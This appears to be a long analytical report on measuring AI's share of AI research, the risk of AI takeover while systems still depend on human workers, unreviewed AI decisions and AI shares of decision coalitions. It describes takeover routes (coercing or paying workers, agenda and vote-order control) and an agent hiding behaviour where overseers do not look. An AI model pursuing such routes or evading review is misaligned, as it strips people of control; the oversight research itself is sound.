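IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026) describes how Anthropic built the index. The company collected about 15,000 model-development tasks from its July 2026 work records, Slack messages and other documents. It grouped them into a tree of 542 categories, 378 at the most detailed level. Claude then investigated how staff do each kind of task and how much AI contributes, and a separate Claude model assigned the automation levels.

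Claude led less than 1% of Anthropic's AI R&D work in February 2026 and 26% in August, according to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*. More than 90% of the work was at AL3 or above, and none was at AL5. Anthropic plans to publish the figures regularly and says other companies could reproduce the index with outside validation, according to Campbell's (2026) *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*.

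The index meets several of the conditions for a useful indicator, since Anthropic can repeat it and published the August reading in mid-September. But a reading of 26% does not mean the company could do without 26% of its people. Every AL4 task still has a human supervisor, and if work on a new model can't continue without the other 74%, a walkout would stop all of that work. In Cotra's terms, the index could reach 90% while the loss from removing people stayed at 100%.

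The July task list will also become outdated, because it will miss new kinds of work that people take up as Claude takes over the old ones. But if Anthropic draws a new list each time, readings from different dates will not be comparable. Publishing results from both lists for a while would show how much the choice matters. Anthropic's own model assigns the ratings, and an outside team could check a sample of them by watching staff at work.

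The speed of the increase makes the index hard to use as a warning. New technologies often spread along an S-shaped curve. If the share was 1% in February and followed such a curve to 26% in August, it would reach 90% about five and a half months later, around February 2027. Two readings are far too few for a forecast, and the last tasks to be automated are probably the hardest. But the fastest arrangement considered earlier, a quarterly survey with a response agreed in advance, has a total delay of six months, so on this curve an alarm at 26% would come too late if 90% were the danger level.

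Accounting figures could supplement the index. A company could publish how it divides its research budget between pay and computing, and how much time its researchers spend on experiments, supervision and planning. Auditors already check payrolls, so the budget split would be hard to falsify. A higher computing share would not necessarily mean that AI had replaced staff, because one very large training run can also raise it.

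### Whether AI research has begun to sustain itself

AI could sustain its own improvement only if each generation sped up research by more than the next improvement grew in difficulty. For example, if every new generation took 30% more research effort than the last, AI would have to make research more than 30% faster each time, or progress would slow. Some companies claim to be getting close to automating research, but none claims to have removed people from the process.

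OpenAI said in its September 2026 post *Research acceleration* that, by its own measurements, it had built an "automated research intern". It meant a system that, under human direction, can carry out well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still set the priorities. More than half of the successful agent tasks lasting four to eight hours needed human intervention, according to the technology site Help Net Security. OpenAI's next target is an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

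In June, Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reported that output per engineer had risen eightfold, though the company said this almost certainly overstated the productivity gain. In a March survey of 130 Anthropic staff, the median estimate was that AI had increased their output fourfold, which the company also considered somewhat high, according to The Decoder. In one experiment, nine Claude agents worked on an open-ended safety research project where the goal was to close a performance gap. They closed 97% of it, compared with 23% for two human researchers, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*. The result suggests that agents can do well when a score tells them whether an idea works, but it is much weaker evidence that they can choose which problem to study.

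Critics pointed out that this was not evidence of a loop. Tom's Hardware noted that Anthropic had published no breakdown separating gains due to self-improvement from those due to computing power, data and human research. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus called the argument a "bait and switch" because it showed people coding faster, not a system improving itself. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong evidence of acceleration in three of four measures of capability, but attributed it to reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering.

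METR, an outside organisation, spent about 11 weeks at Anthropic, from mid-August to late October, with access to training data, results for unreleased models and estimates of computing power. In its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). On Anthropic's own combined benchmark score, the figure was 1.9 times, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

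METR was confident that faster growth in computing power had not caused the acceleration. It attributed roughly 80% of the acceleration to the use of AI, but was very uncertain about that share. If these figures are right, without AI's help Anthropic would have been progressing about 1.2 times as fast as before, instead of 1.9 times.

The best evidence so far that AI is speeding up its own development also shows that people were still essential. METR reported that AI could not yet make highly significant and fully autonomous contributions to the most important parts of training a model, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). Anthropic's researchers described "signs of life" that this could soon change. METR found no convincing evidence of a bottleneck within 12 months, but its view changed during the work and it had little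 confidence in this conclusion. It also warned that the benchmarks favour tasks that are easy to check, and that progress before October 2025 may have been unusually slow, either of which would make the acceleration look larger than it was.

Staff estimates were far higher. In informal Slack polls, employees using the most capable internal model estimated on average that AI made them about 12 times as productive, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. METR treated this as very weak evidence. An earlier METR trial, which Cotra described in her 80,000 Hours interview, had found that AI slowed software developers down. The tools have improved greatly since, but people are poor judges of their own speed. Even if the estimates were accurate, the company would not necessarily be moving 12 times faster. If AI made nine-tenths of the work 12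 times faster and left the rest unchanged, the work overall would go only 5.7 times faster, because the unchanged tenth would take up more than half of the new total time.

Each of these series comes from the company it describes. In May, METR (2026) reviewed an earlier Anthropic risk report and found that the company's summary of a staff survey counted a missing answer as a negative one. It also objected that Anthropic's argument ignored the possibility of substantial acceleration before full automation. In November, METR concluded that Anthropic's public risk report of August had understated the acceleration at the time. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the models of mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but considered it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. If so, they crossed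 it about four months before outsiders could read about it.

Even METR's account depends on what Anthropic allowed it to publish. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster. This is a serious reason, since a detailed explanation of the acceleration could spread it. But Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that the removal makes METR's work harder to check, and METR acknowledges that readers have to trust its judgment.

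Outsiders who rely on released models may also notice a change late. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (RSI stands for recursive self-improvement), the commentator thezvi argues that public models alone could support the view that progress jumped once and otherwise kept its old pace, but that unreleased models make this view untenable. On 20 November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, based on METR's tests of public models, that the capabilities relevant to AI research were also becoming harder to measure.

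### Taking power while still needing people

AI systems could take power without being self-sufficient. Cotra concedes that they might control the world while people still did essential physical tasks. They could persuade some workers that the arrangement was good for them, pay others and threaten the rest. Slave owners and colonial rulers controlled people whose labour they depended on. Kulveit and colleagues point out that even the worst regimes needed human labour, but this is a stronger reason to expect limits on how badly rulers treat their workers than to expect the workers to regain control.

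Self-sufficiency is a lagging indicator of takeover, since AI systems could take over before they can maintain themselves. It is more closely tied to human extinction, because AI systems that killed everyone before reaching that point would also destroy themselves. Cotra still finds the concept useful for forecasting takeover, because a system trying to seize power would be likely to take steps towards self-sufficiency, and people could watch for those steps.

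Tracking how many people AI systems need to cooperate with them would give earlier warning. Twenty million workers at $50,000 a year would cost $1 trillion, which would be very hard to pay in secret. Ten thousand workers would cost $500 million, which a large company could spend without attracting much notice. Cotra thinks that once the number falls to thousands or hundreds, a small group of coerced people or willing defectors becomes a serious part of the danger. Going from 20 million to 10,000 takes about 11 halvings, or about 22 years if the number halves every two years and five and a half if it halves every six months.

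The number of people able to do the work matters as much as the number needed. Suppose AI systems needed 150,000 technicians and 200,000 people had the skill. If just over a quarter of those people refused to work, too few would be left. If the systems needed only 10,000, more than 95% would have to refuse. Governments could use professional registers and employers' records to estimate both numbers for critical trades, such as maintaining chip-making machines or high-voltage lines.

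AI could enlarge the pool of possible workers by directing people who lack the necessary skills. Cotra and Lee discussed a society in which workers wear cameras and earpieces and an AI tells them exactly what to do. Lee hoped people would not put up with this, but thought it could be technically possible a decade or more before robots could replace human workers cost-effectively. Specialists would then lose their leverage long before AI stopped needing human labour, and the total number of workers might not change. A chip plant or an electricity company could test for this every year by having new hires follow AI instructions for a set of repairs on training equipment and comparing their results with those of experienced staff.

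## The share of important decisions made without meaningful human review

A technician who follows an AI's instructions through an earpiece still has a job but decides very little. The same can happen to a benefits officer or a programmer who approves whatever a system recommends, and payroll figures would not show it. A more direct indicator is the share of important decisions that people leave to AI without meaningful human review:

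share = D / N

This share is the number of important decisions that people delegated to AI and did not meaningfully review, divided by the total number of important decisions in the same period. It depends heavily on how investigators define important decisions, delegation and meaningful review.

### What to count

If a programmer approves a coding agent's plan and the agent then runs 300 commands on its own, a person has reviewed every decision if only the plan counts as one, but only 1 in 301 if each command counts too. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) offers a sensible rule for research work, which is to count "contributions". A contribution is a unit of work that changes the organisation's products or beliefs and for which some person or team is accountable, even if it took hundreds of agent runs. A public agency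 could similarly count outcomes that affect somebody, such as a refused benefit.

A decision's importance depends mainly on how much harm a wrong choice would do and whether anyone could undo it. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a scale from 0 to 10 for harm by its coding agent. Overwriting a scratch file scores 0, deleting rows from a live database scores 7, and irreversible harm to a whole company scores 10. Weighting decisions by importance can greatly change the share that counts as unreviewed. If officials review all 9,900 of a month's routine decisions and none of its 100 major ones, the unreviewed share is 1%. If each major decision counts as much as 100 routine ones, it is about 50%. Any set of weights is open to argument, so it is safer to publish a separate figure for each level of severity.

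People delegate a decision to an AI when its output determines the outcome unless someone intervenes. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) distinguishes people in the loop, who approve each decision, from people on the loop, who monitor the system and handle exceptions, and people over the loop, who set objectives and check overall results. Only the first arrangement requires a person to act on every decision.

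Review is meaningful if the reviewer has the time, information, skill and authority to reject the AI's output, and sometimes does so. Sienicki and Sienicki add that the reviewer must be able to change the outcome. According to *When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026), a person in the loop has no meaningful control if they receive the wrong evidence or become involved only after the consequential step.

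Some common arrangements are hard to classify. Suppose an AI ranks 500 job applicants and a manager interviews the top ten. The manager may judge those ten carefully, but nobody has reviewed the 490 rejections, so the count should be ten reviewed decisions out of 500. Or suppose a benefits system stops a payment after 48 hours unless an officer objects. Her silence doesn't show that she looked at the case, so only cases she opened and had time to read should count as reviewed.

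Someone who approves a whole plan reviews its goal and method, but not everything the agent does afterward. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) notes that someone who approves a high-level plan cannot catch a low-level error in carrying it out. If an agent takes an important action that the plan didn't specify, investigators should count it as a separate decision.

### Four candidate readings

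The easiest measure to collect is the share of decisions that somebody nominally reviewed, which organisations can take from existing records, but it shows only that a person signed off. *LAAF* (2026), a framework for accountability in AI applications, distinguishes such "ceremonial" review from substantive review, in which the reviewer questions the evidence and reasoning.

The time spent on each review can rule out meaningful review but cannot establish it. Nobody can read a 20-page file in three seconds, but a reviewer who had the file open for ten minutes may not have been reading it. Payroll records offer a stricter check. If a proper review takes six minutes, one person can do about 70 in a seven-hour day, so 9,000 reviews need about 129 working days. An agency that paid for only 20 days of reviewing can have properly reviewed at most 1,400 of those cases, or 16%, even if its software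 recorded more.

The override rate is the share of the AI's outputs that reviewers reject or change. A low rate can mean that the AI makes few errors or that reviewers aren't checking its outputs. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) therefore recommends comparing the override rate with the AI's measured error rate.

| AI error rate | Override rate | What the pair implies |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.5% | Reviewers catch at most one error in 20 |
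| 0.5% | 0.5% | Reviewers may catch every error, or reject cases at random |
| 0.5% | 10% | At least 95% of overrides reject correct output |

The bottom row shows why a high override rate does not prove good oversight. *Just AI Governance and the Forbidden-Boundary Principle* (2026) recommends also examining the reasons for rejections and a sample of the cases. The comparison also requires someone to measure the AI's errors independently of the reviewers.

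A seeded-error test avoids this problem because the inspector plants known mistakes among the cases and counts how many the reviewers catch. The main difficulty is making the planted errors realistic. If they are cruder than the AI's own errors, the test will overstate how many real errors reviewers catch, and *Counting the Bandages* (2026) cites evidence that this can happen. People also miss more errors when errors are rare. In a 2005 experiment on visual search, Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues found that people missed about 7% of targets when half the images contained one, but about 30% when only one image in 100 did. An inspector who plants errors in every tenth case may therefore make reviewers more alert than usual.

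### A worked example

Suppose an agency makes 10,000 important decisions with AI in a year, and staff sign off 9,000 of them. On paper, 10% lack human review. An inspector then plants 200 errors among the cases that staff review, and they catch 50. Treating this catch rate of 25% as the share of reviews that were real gives

real reviews = 9,000 × 50/200 = 2,250

share without effective review = (10,000 − 2,250) / 10,000 = 77.5%

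With 200 planted errors, the catch rate has a margin of error of about six percentage points, so the share of decisions without effective review is probably between 72% and 83%. The range would be wider if a few reviewers saw most of the planted errors, because one careless person could then affect many results.

The calculation assumes that each review catches either every error or none. If careful reviews catch 80% of planted errors and careless ones catch none, about 31% of the reviews were careful, and the share without effective review falls to 72%. Staff may even have reviewed all 9,000 cases carefully and missed errors that were very hard to spot. These explanations all fit the same catch rate, and the result is the same for the people affected. If the AI gets 2% of cases wrong and reviewers catch a quarter of the errors they see, 155 of the 200 wrong decisions will take effect, compared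 with the 20 someone would expect from the figure on paper.

### Automation bias

Automation bias is the tendency to rely too heavily on automated output and discount information that contradicts it. *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026) summarises an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 40 mammograms with AI suggestions. The suggestions for 12 of the mammograms were deliberately wrong. Inexperienced radiologists gave the correct rating in 79.7% of cases when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%. Part of the gap may reflect help from the correct suggestions, and few hospitals would use a system that was wrong 30% of the time. Still, experience did not fully protect the radiologists from following bad advice.

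Other medical studies report much lower rates, partly because they use a different denominator. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), medical experts made 560 AI-supported estimates of the proportion of tumour cells in tissue. They changed their judgment to agree with the AI in 67 cases, and in 38 of those their original judgment was correct. Those 38 cases are about 7% of all the estimates, but more than half of the changes. Time pressure did not raise the rate, though it appeared to make the errors larger.

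*A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) reports a randomised trial in which AI assistance improved pathologists' accuracy overall. Only 12 of 5,264 AI-assisted observations (0.2%) met its strict definition of harm from adopting an erroneous prediction. But the AI was wrong in just 120 observations. If all 12 were among these, as the definition suggests, about one in ten of the AI's errors led to harm. This rate is more useful than 0.2% for estimating how well people would catch a failing system.

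The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people checked AI suggestions while labelling data. They corrected fewer errors when a correction took extra work or when they thought well of AI.

People also disregard correct AI advice. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compared members of the US Military Academy at West Point with the general public. One group followed wrong AI advice at a rate of 9.0% and the other at 3.9%, and both disregarded correct advice more often than they followed wrong advice. Automation bias therefore varies, so statisticians would have to measure it in each setting.

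Asking reviewers how well they are doing is no substitute for measuring their performance. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), 36 people supervised a coding agent whose work contained hidden defects. They ran tests and inspected the output but did not produce the evidence that would have exposed a silent defect. Their success varied greatly between tasks, while their confidence hardly changed.

### Insurance and unemployment benefits

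In 2023, ProPublica reported that doctors at the American health insurer Cigna had refused more than 300,000 claims over two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. A computer program had flagged claims where the test did not match the diagnosis, and doctors signed the refusals in batches. Cigna disputed the report and said that the reviews took place after treatment, so they did not deny anyone care. The program followed fixed rules and was much simpler than today's AI, but a count based only on doctors' signatures would have treated every refusal as reviewed.

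Between 2013 and 2015, the MiDAS computer system at Michigan's unemployment agency accused tens of thousands of claimants of fraud. The state later found that about 85% of some 40,000 accusations the system made alone were wrong, as were 44% of some 22,600 in which staff played a part. The two groups of cases may have differed, so human involvement may not explain the whole gap. The 44% error rate also shows that staff involvement is far from a guarantee of accuracy.

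### A company that doubled its output

In *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) studied 28 months of records from a software company, covering 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests. A pull request is a proposed change to shared code, which a colleague traditionally checks before it is added. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer told staff to use AI to double each engineer's completed changes within 12 months. By April 2026, the average developer was submitting 44.3 changes a month, up from 21.2 in early 2025, and about 90% of changes carried the company's label for AI-written work.

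The number of people reviewing code rose only 1.5-fold while the total number of changes rose 3.1-fold.

| Share of changes | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Any human review | 89% | 68% |
| Human review with a written comment | about 39% | about 21% |
| Automated AI review | about 19% | about 84% |

Given the growth in volume, these shares mean that the number of changes with a written human comment rose by about two-thirds, while the number with no human review rose about ninefold. The median reviewer commented on about three changes a month throughout, but the number they approved without comment doubled.

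Approval without comment does not prove carelessness, because a reviewer may read good code closely and have nothing to add. The study by He and colleagues also found no sudden drop in quality. The share of changes that reversed earlier ones did not rise, and developers did not need to fix their AI-written changes unusually often. The researchers caution that these measures miss many defects and long-term maintenance problems. They studied a single company with generous AI budgets, where developers chose when to adopt the tools. The study still shows that the reviewed share can fall by 21 percentage points while the company's main performance figure shows only success.

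Bodkin and colleagues found a similar pattern in leading open-source AI projects, where output rose while human review comments per line of code fell.

### Approving the actions of AI agents

An AI agent may ask for approval dozens or hundreds of times a day. Anthropic reports that users of Claude Code, its coding agent, approve 97% of requests to run a command. Most commands are harmless, so that figure by itself is weak evidence of careless review. Anthropic also ran a seeded-error test, in which it hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study without telling them which behaviour it was measuring. Partway through each session, one request displayed a clearly dangerous command, which would do no harm if approved. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% when the request came early in a session and about 5% when it came after 50 or more others.

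Auto mode, an automated check that replaces most of these requests, blocked 89.0% of the same commands. People stopped only six that it would have allowed, so adding their judgment to the automated check would have raised the total to 89.6%. Anthropic published these results to justify making auto mode the default. The testers were also not protecting their own projects, and people guarding their own files might do better. However, low stakes do not easily explain the decline within sessions, because the stakes were equally low at the start.

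Users reject 39% of the plans Claude Code presents, compared with 3% of individual commands. They seem to scrutinise decisions that are rare and that they can understand, though some rejections may reflect preferences rather than errors. Individual requests are often hard to judge. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examines 290 reports of trouble with agents and files, and finds that flawed user review contributed to 105. In 80 cases, users had approved actions automatically, and in 31 the request was uninformative, for instance because it showed a command but not its effect on the files.

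Experienced users often stop approving each step. According to the newsletter Resilient Cyber, Anthropic research found that new users let Claude Code approve everything automatically in about 20% of sessions, and that this rose to over 40% by the time users had completed 750 sessions. Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic's Claude Code* adds that experienced users interrupt the agent more often during complex tasks. They may have switched from approving each action to monitoring the agent and stepping in when needed. But *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) warns that repeated approval can reflect fatigue rather than preference, so not every standing permission is a considered choice.

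Few organisations could reconstruct what their staff approved. Only 20% of the developers in *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) logged or audited agents' actions. According to *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026), people at the companies building the most advanced AI review only a small part of what agents do, usually after other AI agents have checked it.

As more users adopt auto mode, the share of commands that people approve will fall sharply, but the share of dangerous commands that get blocked may rise. Oversight would then appear to weaken if measured by the number of human reviews, but to improve if measured by how many deliberately planted errors the whole system catches. Investigators need both measures, because an automated check can prevent damage today without keeping anyone informed enough to take over.

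### Whether oversight wears down the overseer

*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) argues that supervising AI agents erodes the abilities that supervision requires. The paper starts from the "irony of automation" that the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described in 1983. The more a machine does, the less practice and awareness its operators keep, yet they still have to take over in the rare and difficult cases. Users of AI agents also have to pursue their own goals while checking plans, tools and results that arrive faster than they can read them. They fall back on shortcuts, such as trusting fluent writing or assuming that the agent will do exactly what its plan describes.

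Training could make this worse. Developers often use people's approval to judge how well a system has done. If tired users approve confident, easily skimmed summaries, training will produce more of them, and later errors will be harder to notice. Mitchell and colleagues also warn that an agent able to predict what its overseer won't inspect could hide problematic behaviour.

Mitchell and colleagues recommend that reviewers record their own judgment before seeing the AI's, and that software group related actions and require explicit confirmation before serious steps. They say employers should schedule breaks, rotate staff, have them regularly work without AI, and stop rewarding them for volume. They also recommend that employers check whether review times fall while approval rates stay constant, whether staff disagree with the AI less often over time, and whether staff catch planted errors.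 A missed error could lead to a break or retraining. Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge that this monitoring is workplace surveillance, which managers could misuse, and that Goodhart's law applies to it.

In response to objections, Mitchell and colleagues argue that people won't adapt to agents as they did to search engines, because a search engine returns results for people to judge, whereas an agent takes actions for them to authorise, and agents are improving too fast for people to catch up. They agree that better explanations and logs are necessary but don't expect them to solve the problem, because overloaded people seldom read explanations closely and a wrong explanation can increase misplaced trust. They also reject the idea that better-aligned AI will make oversight unnecessary, because nobody has demonstrated such systems and current rules still require oversight.

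Mitchell and colleagues make a stronger case for fatigue and overreliance than for lasting damage. The fall from 17% to 5% in Anthropic's test occurred within single sessions, and a rest might have reversed it. Evidence of lasting decline, such as the Polish colonoscopy study, is still sparse, and some of what they cite is users' own reports. Anthropic's results also suggest taking routine approvals away from people instead of helping people handle them better. Mitchell and colleagues partly agree, since they recommend automated checks and limits that save human attention for decisions that need judgment.

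Bodkin and colleagues accept the diagnosis and propose testing understanding directly. In a comprehension audit, an independent auditor picks a piece of AI research and questions the people responsible for it, who must explain it without AI help. If they fail, the company pauses any release that depends on the work. If staff failed to understand a quarter of the company's work, 17 randomly chosen audits would have a 99% chance of finding at least one failure. At 5%, it would take 90 audits. These audits don't require planted errors, but they depend on the auditor's judgment and require months of access to the company.

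### Legal duties and public registers

Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires companies to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand a system's limits, stay aware of automation bias, interpret the system's output, disregard or reverse it, and stop the system. The article sets no minimum review time and no minimum share of errors that reviewers must catch, so an organisation might claim to comply even if its reviewers missed three-quarters of the errors planted to test them.

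These duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026. An amendment that took effect in July moved the date to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems, including those used in employment, credit assessment and law enforcement, according to the National Law Review. For AI inside products such as medical devices, the date is now 2 August 2028, according to the trade association Leaseurope. Regulators will therefore wait at least 16 months longer for any evidence about oversight that the law might produce.

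The EU's General Data Protection Regulation restricts decisions based solely on automated processing if they have legal or similarly significant effects. In December 2023, the EU's Court of Justice ruled that a credit score can be such a decision when a lender relies heavily on it. The same reasoning might apply to an AI's ranking of job applicants when a manager looks only at the top ten.

Public registers of government AI describe human involvement but do not measure it. The United Kingdom's Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard covers how often public bodies use a tool, what part staff play in the decision and how people can appeal. The Dutch algorithm register includes a description of human intervention. The inventories that American federal agencies published for 2024 listed more than 1,700 AI uses. An entry stating that an officer makes the final decision could describe an officer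 who reads every file or one who signs 500 an hour. The registers would become much more useful if agencies added the yearly number of decisions, the hours they paid staff to review them, the override rate and the result of the latest seeded-error test.

### Whether a national figure is possible

A small set of separate figures is more realistic than a single national one. These could cover benefit refusals, large insurance claims, credit applications, medical scans and software changes in essential services, where organisations already keep case records and many regulators have some right to inspect them. A single national figure would not be credible because nobody has a list of all the important decisions in a country, most private firms keep no comparable records, and the total would depend on how statisticians weighed a refused loan against a missed tumour.

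Seeded-error tests would need about 1,100 planted errors in each round to reliably detect a fall in the catch rate from 25% to 20%. If inspectors planted errors in 1% of reviewed cases, they would need 110,000 cases per round. A national benefits agency could supply that many, but small insurers would have to pool their results. Inspectors would also have to ensure that no planted error took effect. They could copy Anthropic's method, which changed what the reviewer saw but not what the system would do.

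Organisations can track real defects to check the results of tests that use planted ones. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) proposes that AI companies record, for a random sample of AI-generated work, what human review each item received, which defects people later found and how long it took to find them. Other organisations could do the same, although defects that take a year to find can't give much warning.

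Regulators should not treat every rise in the unreviewed share as a failure. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites two systems with almost the same unaided accuracy that needed people to review 39.2% and 29.6% of their work to reach the same reliability. An organisation might also be justified in skipping review if it first shows that errors are rare. *Counting the Bandages* suggests that checking about 3/q cases and finding no errors is enough to show that the error rate is below q. For a rate of 2%, that means checking about 150 cases. This protects against individual mistakes, but it doesn't preserve anyone's ability to take back control of the decisions.

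Organisations could improve these readings without improving review. They could describe a system that effectively decides as one that only advises, or split one large decision into many small ones that staff can easily approve. Reviewers might leave files open to meet a minimum review time, or change trivial details to meet a target override rate. According to FinTech Global's *Brussels delays high-risk AI rules, not the rulebook itself*, some activities that people review fall outside the high-risk category in EU law. A firm might therefore add a nominal reviewer to avoid the stricter rules.

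Payroll hours are harder to fake than review records, and inspectors could keep planted errors secret by drawing them from the AI's own past mistakes. Reviewers could still raise their catch rate by giving each file to another AI. This might improve the decisions, but the catch rate would no longer measure human review. An inspector could detect this by repeating the test in a supervised room without AI. If reviewers caught 80% of errors at their desks and 25% in the room, AI would be doing most of the reviewing as well as making the decisions.

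## Concentration of decision authority

People can review every case carefully and still lack the authority to decide. Suppose a bank grants a loan only if both a loan officer and an AI system approve it. The officer reads every application closely and often rejects ones the AI accepted, so no decision goes unreviewed. But nobody can get a loan that the AI opposes. Investigators therefore also have to ask whose agreement is enough to settle an outcome.

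### Decisive coalitions

The RAND report *A Formal Model of How Artificial Intelligence Erodes Human Agency* (Moon and Boudreaux, 2026) analyzes this using social choice theory, the mathematics of how groups make decisions. It models decisions in terms of decisive coalitions, which are sets of actors whose agreement is enough to settle an outcome, whatever everyone else wants. A decisive coalition is minimal if losing any one member would stop it from being decisive. At the bank, the officer and the AI form the only minimal coalition that can grant a loan, but either of them alone can refuse one.

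In their model, AI can reduce human agency in three ways.

- **Human disenfranchisement:** organisations automate people out of decision-making roles, so fewer people have a say.
- **AI enfranchisement:** AI systems gain decision-making power of their own and become members of decisive groups.
- **AI agenda control:** AI systems shape which options reach the people who decide.

Moon and Boudreaux propose tracking the distribution of decisive coalitions, the size of minimal coalitions and the composition of minimal coalitions. Several formulas would fit these names. Simple versions, which are not RAND's own notation, are

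distribution: pᵢ = mᵢ / M

size: s = number of members in the smallest minimal coalition

composition: h = humans in a minimal coalition / all its members

M is the number of minimal coalitions, and mᵢ is the number that include member i. A member with pᵢ = 0 never affects the outcome, and a member with pᵢ = 1 can block any decision.

### A committee of five

In a hypothetical committee of five that decides by majority, any three members can settle a question. This gives ten minimal coalitions, and each member belongs to six of them. The table shows what happens if AI systems take over the seats one at a time.

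| AI members | All-human coalitions | Mixed coalitions | All-AI coalitions | Average human share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 100% |
| 1 | 4 | 6 | 0 | 80% |
| 2 | 1 | 9 | 0 | 60% |
| 3 | 0 | 9 | 1 | 40% |
| 4 | 0 | 6 | 4 | 20% |
| 5 | 0 | 0 | 10 | 0% |

With two AI members, every winning coalition still needs a person, but the three people can get their way without AI support only if they are unanimous. Once a third AI replaces a person, the AI members can settle everything without the two remaining people, who can settle nothing by themselves. The average human share is a poor warning of this change because it falls by the same 20 points at each step. The number of all-human winning coalitions is a better warning because it drops from ten to four to one before it reaches zero.

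The table treats the AI members as independent, but two copies of the same model would probably vote together and so act as one member with two votes. There would then be four minimal coalitions: the AI pair with any one of the three humans, or all three humans together. The pair would belong to 75% of these coalitions and each human to only 50%, even though the committee's seats and voting rule are unchanged.

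Disenfranchisement affects other measures, such as the size of the smallest coalition. If the committee had no AI members but shrank from five people to three and then to one because AI did the preparatory work, the smallest coalition would shrink from three people to two and then to one, while remaining entirely human.

Control of the agenda might not change any official measure of decision authority. Suppose an AI without a vote screens ten proposals and passes three on to five human members. On paper, any three members can adopt a proposal, which makes ten possible coalitions. In practice, a proposal also needs the AI to pass it on, so the AI belongs to all ten coalitions, while each person belongs to six.

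An AI could even decide a committee's result without excluding any option, by setting the order of the votes. Suppose one of three members ranks option A above B above C, another ranks B above C above A, and the third ranks C above A above B. A beats B by two votes to one, B beats C, and C beats A. If members vote for what they prefer, and the committee votes on two options and then puts the winner against the remaining one, the option that enters last always wins.

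### The end state

The RAND model has an end state in which a single minimal coalition is decisive for all choices. This coalition resembles the dictator in Arrow's impossibility theorem, which the textbook chapter *Aggregation* uses to help explain why no voting rule is perfect when there are three or more alternatives. A standard proof shows that, under the theorem's conditions, any decisive group of two or more members contains a smaller decisive group, so repeating the step leaves one person who decides everything.

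The number of minimal coalitions is not enough to recognise a dangerous end state. A jury that must be unanimous has a single minimal coalition, all 12 jurors, which settles every verdict, yet few people would say that the jurors have lost their agency. A country with one absolute ruler also has a single minimal coalition, and so does a committee that has handed every decision to one AI. The size and composition of the coalition distinguish these cases.

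Moon and Boudreaux treat the end state as the point at which the loss of control becomes irreversible. In the RAND interview *Will We Know If AI Takes Over?* (2026), Boudreaux gives three reasons people might not be able to regain their agency: the AI systems in control would have to choose to return power, people might no longer have the skills or expertise to take it back, and removing AI from so many decision-making structures would be costly and complex. These predictions about behaviour, skills and cost are plausible, but counting coalitions can't confirm them.

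Counting coalitions can help show who could change the rules. Humans could still regain control of a committee with three AI members out of five if a human parliament can replace those members. Investigators should therefore find the minimal coalitions that could remove the AI members, as well as those that could decide the committee's ordinary business. If no all-human coalition at any level could remove the AI members, people would have lost much of their ability to regain control.

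The same method works for a single action, such as a six-month pause in deploying new AI systems. Each minimal coalition would be a set of decision-makers who could make the pause hold by agreeing to it, but not if any one of them withdrew. If the smallest such coalition grew from four companies and two governments to 30 companies and ten governments, a pause would become much harder to arrange, even though authority had become less concentrated. Growth in the coalitions needed to stop AI can therefore be as bad a sign as a decline in their size.

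### Courts, central banks, armed forces and companies

No major court or central bank is known to have given an AI system a vote, so their voting coalitions are probably still entirely human. Changes are likely to appear first in the work done before a vote.

| Body | Who can settle an outcome on paper | Where AI could set the agenda | Records needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| US federal appeal court | Usually two of three judges | Sorting appeals, summarising files, finding precedents | All appeals, with the software's ranking of each |
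| Bank of England's rate-setting committee | Five of nine members | Forecasts and policy options | Votes, discarded forecasts and options |
| Armed forces | Often one commander, plus those who must carry out the order | Threat warnings and target lists | Rejected targets, approval times, who could have refused |
| Company board | A majority of directors | Board papers, candidates for mergers or senior posts | Proposals that never reached the board |
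| AI company | Whoever can approve a training run or release | Choice of experiments, summaries of safety tests | Approvers' names, access rights, results left out of summaries |

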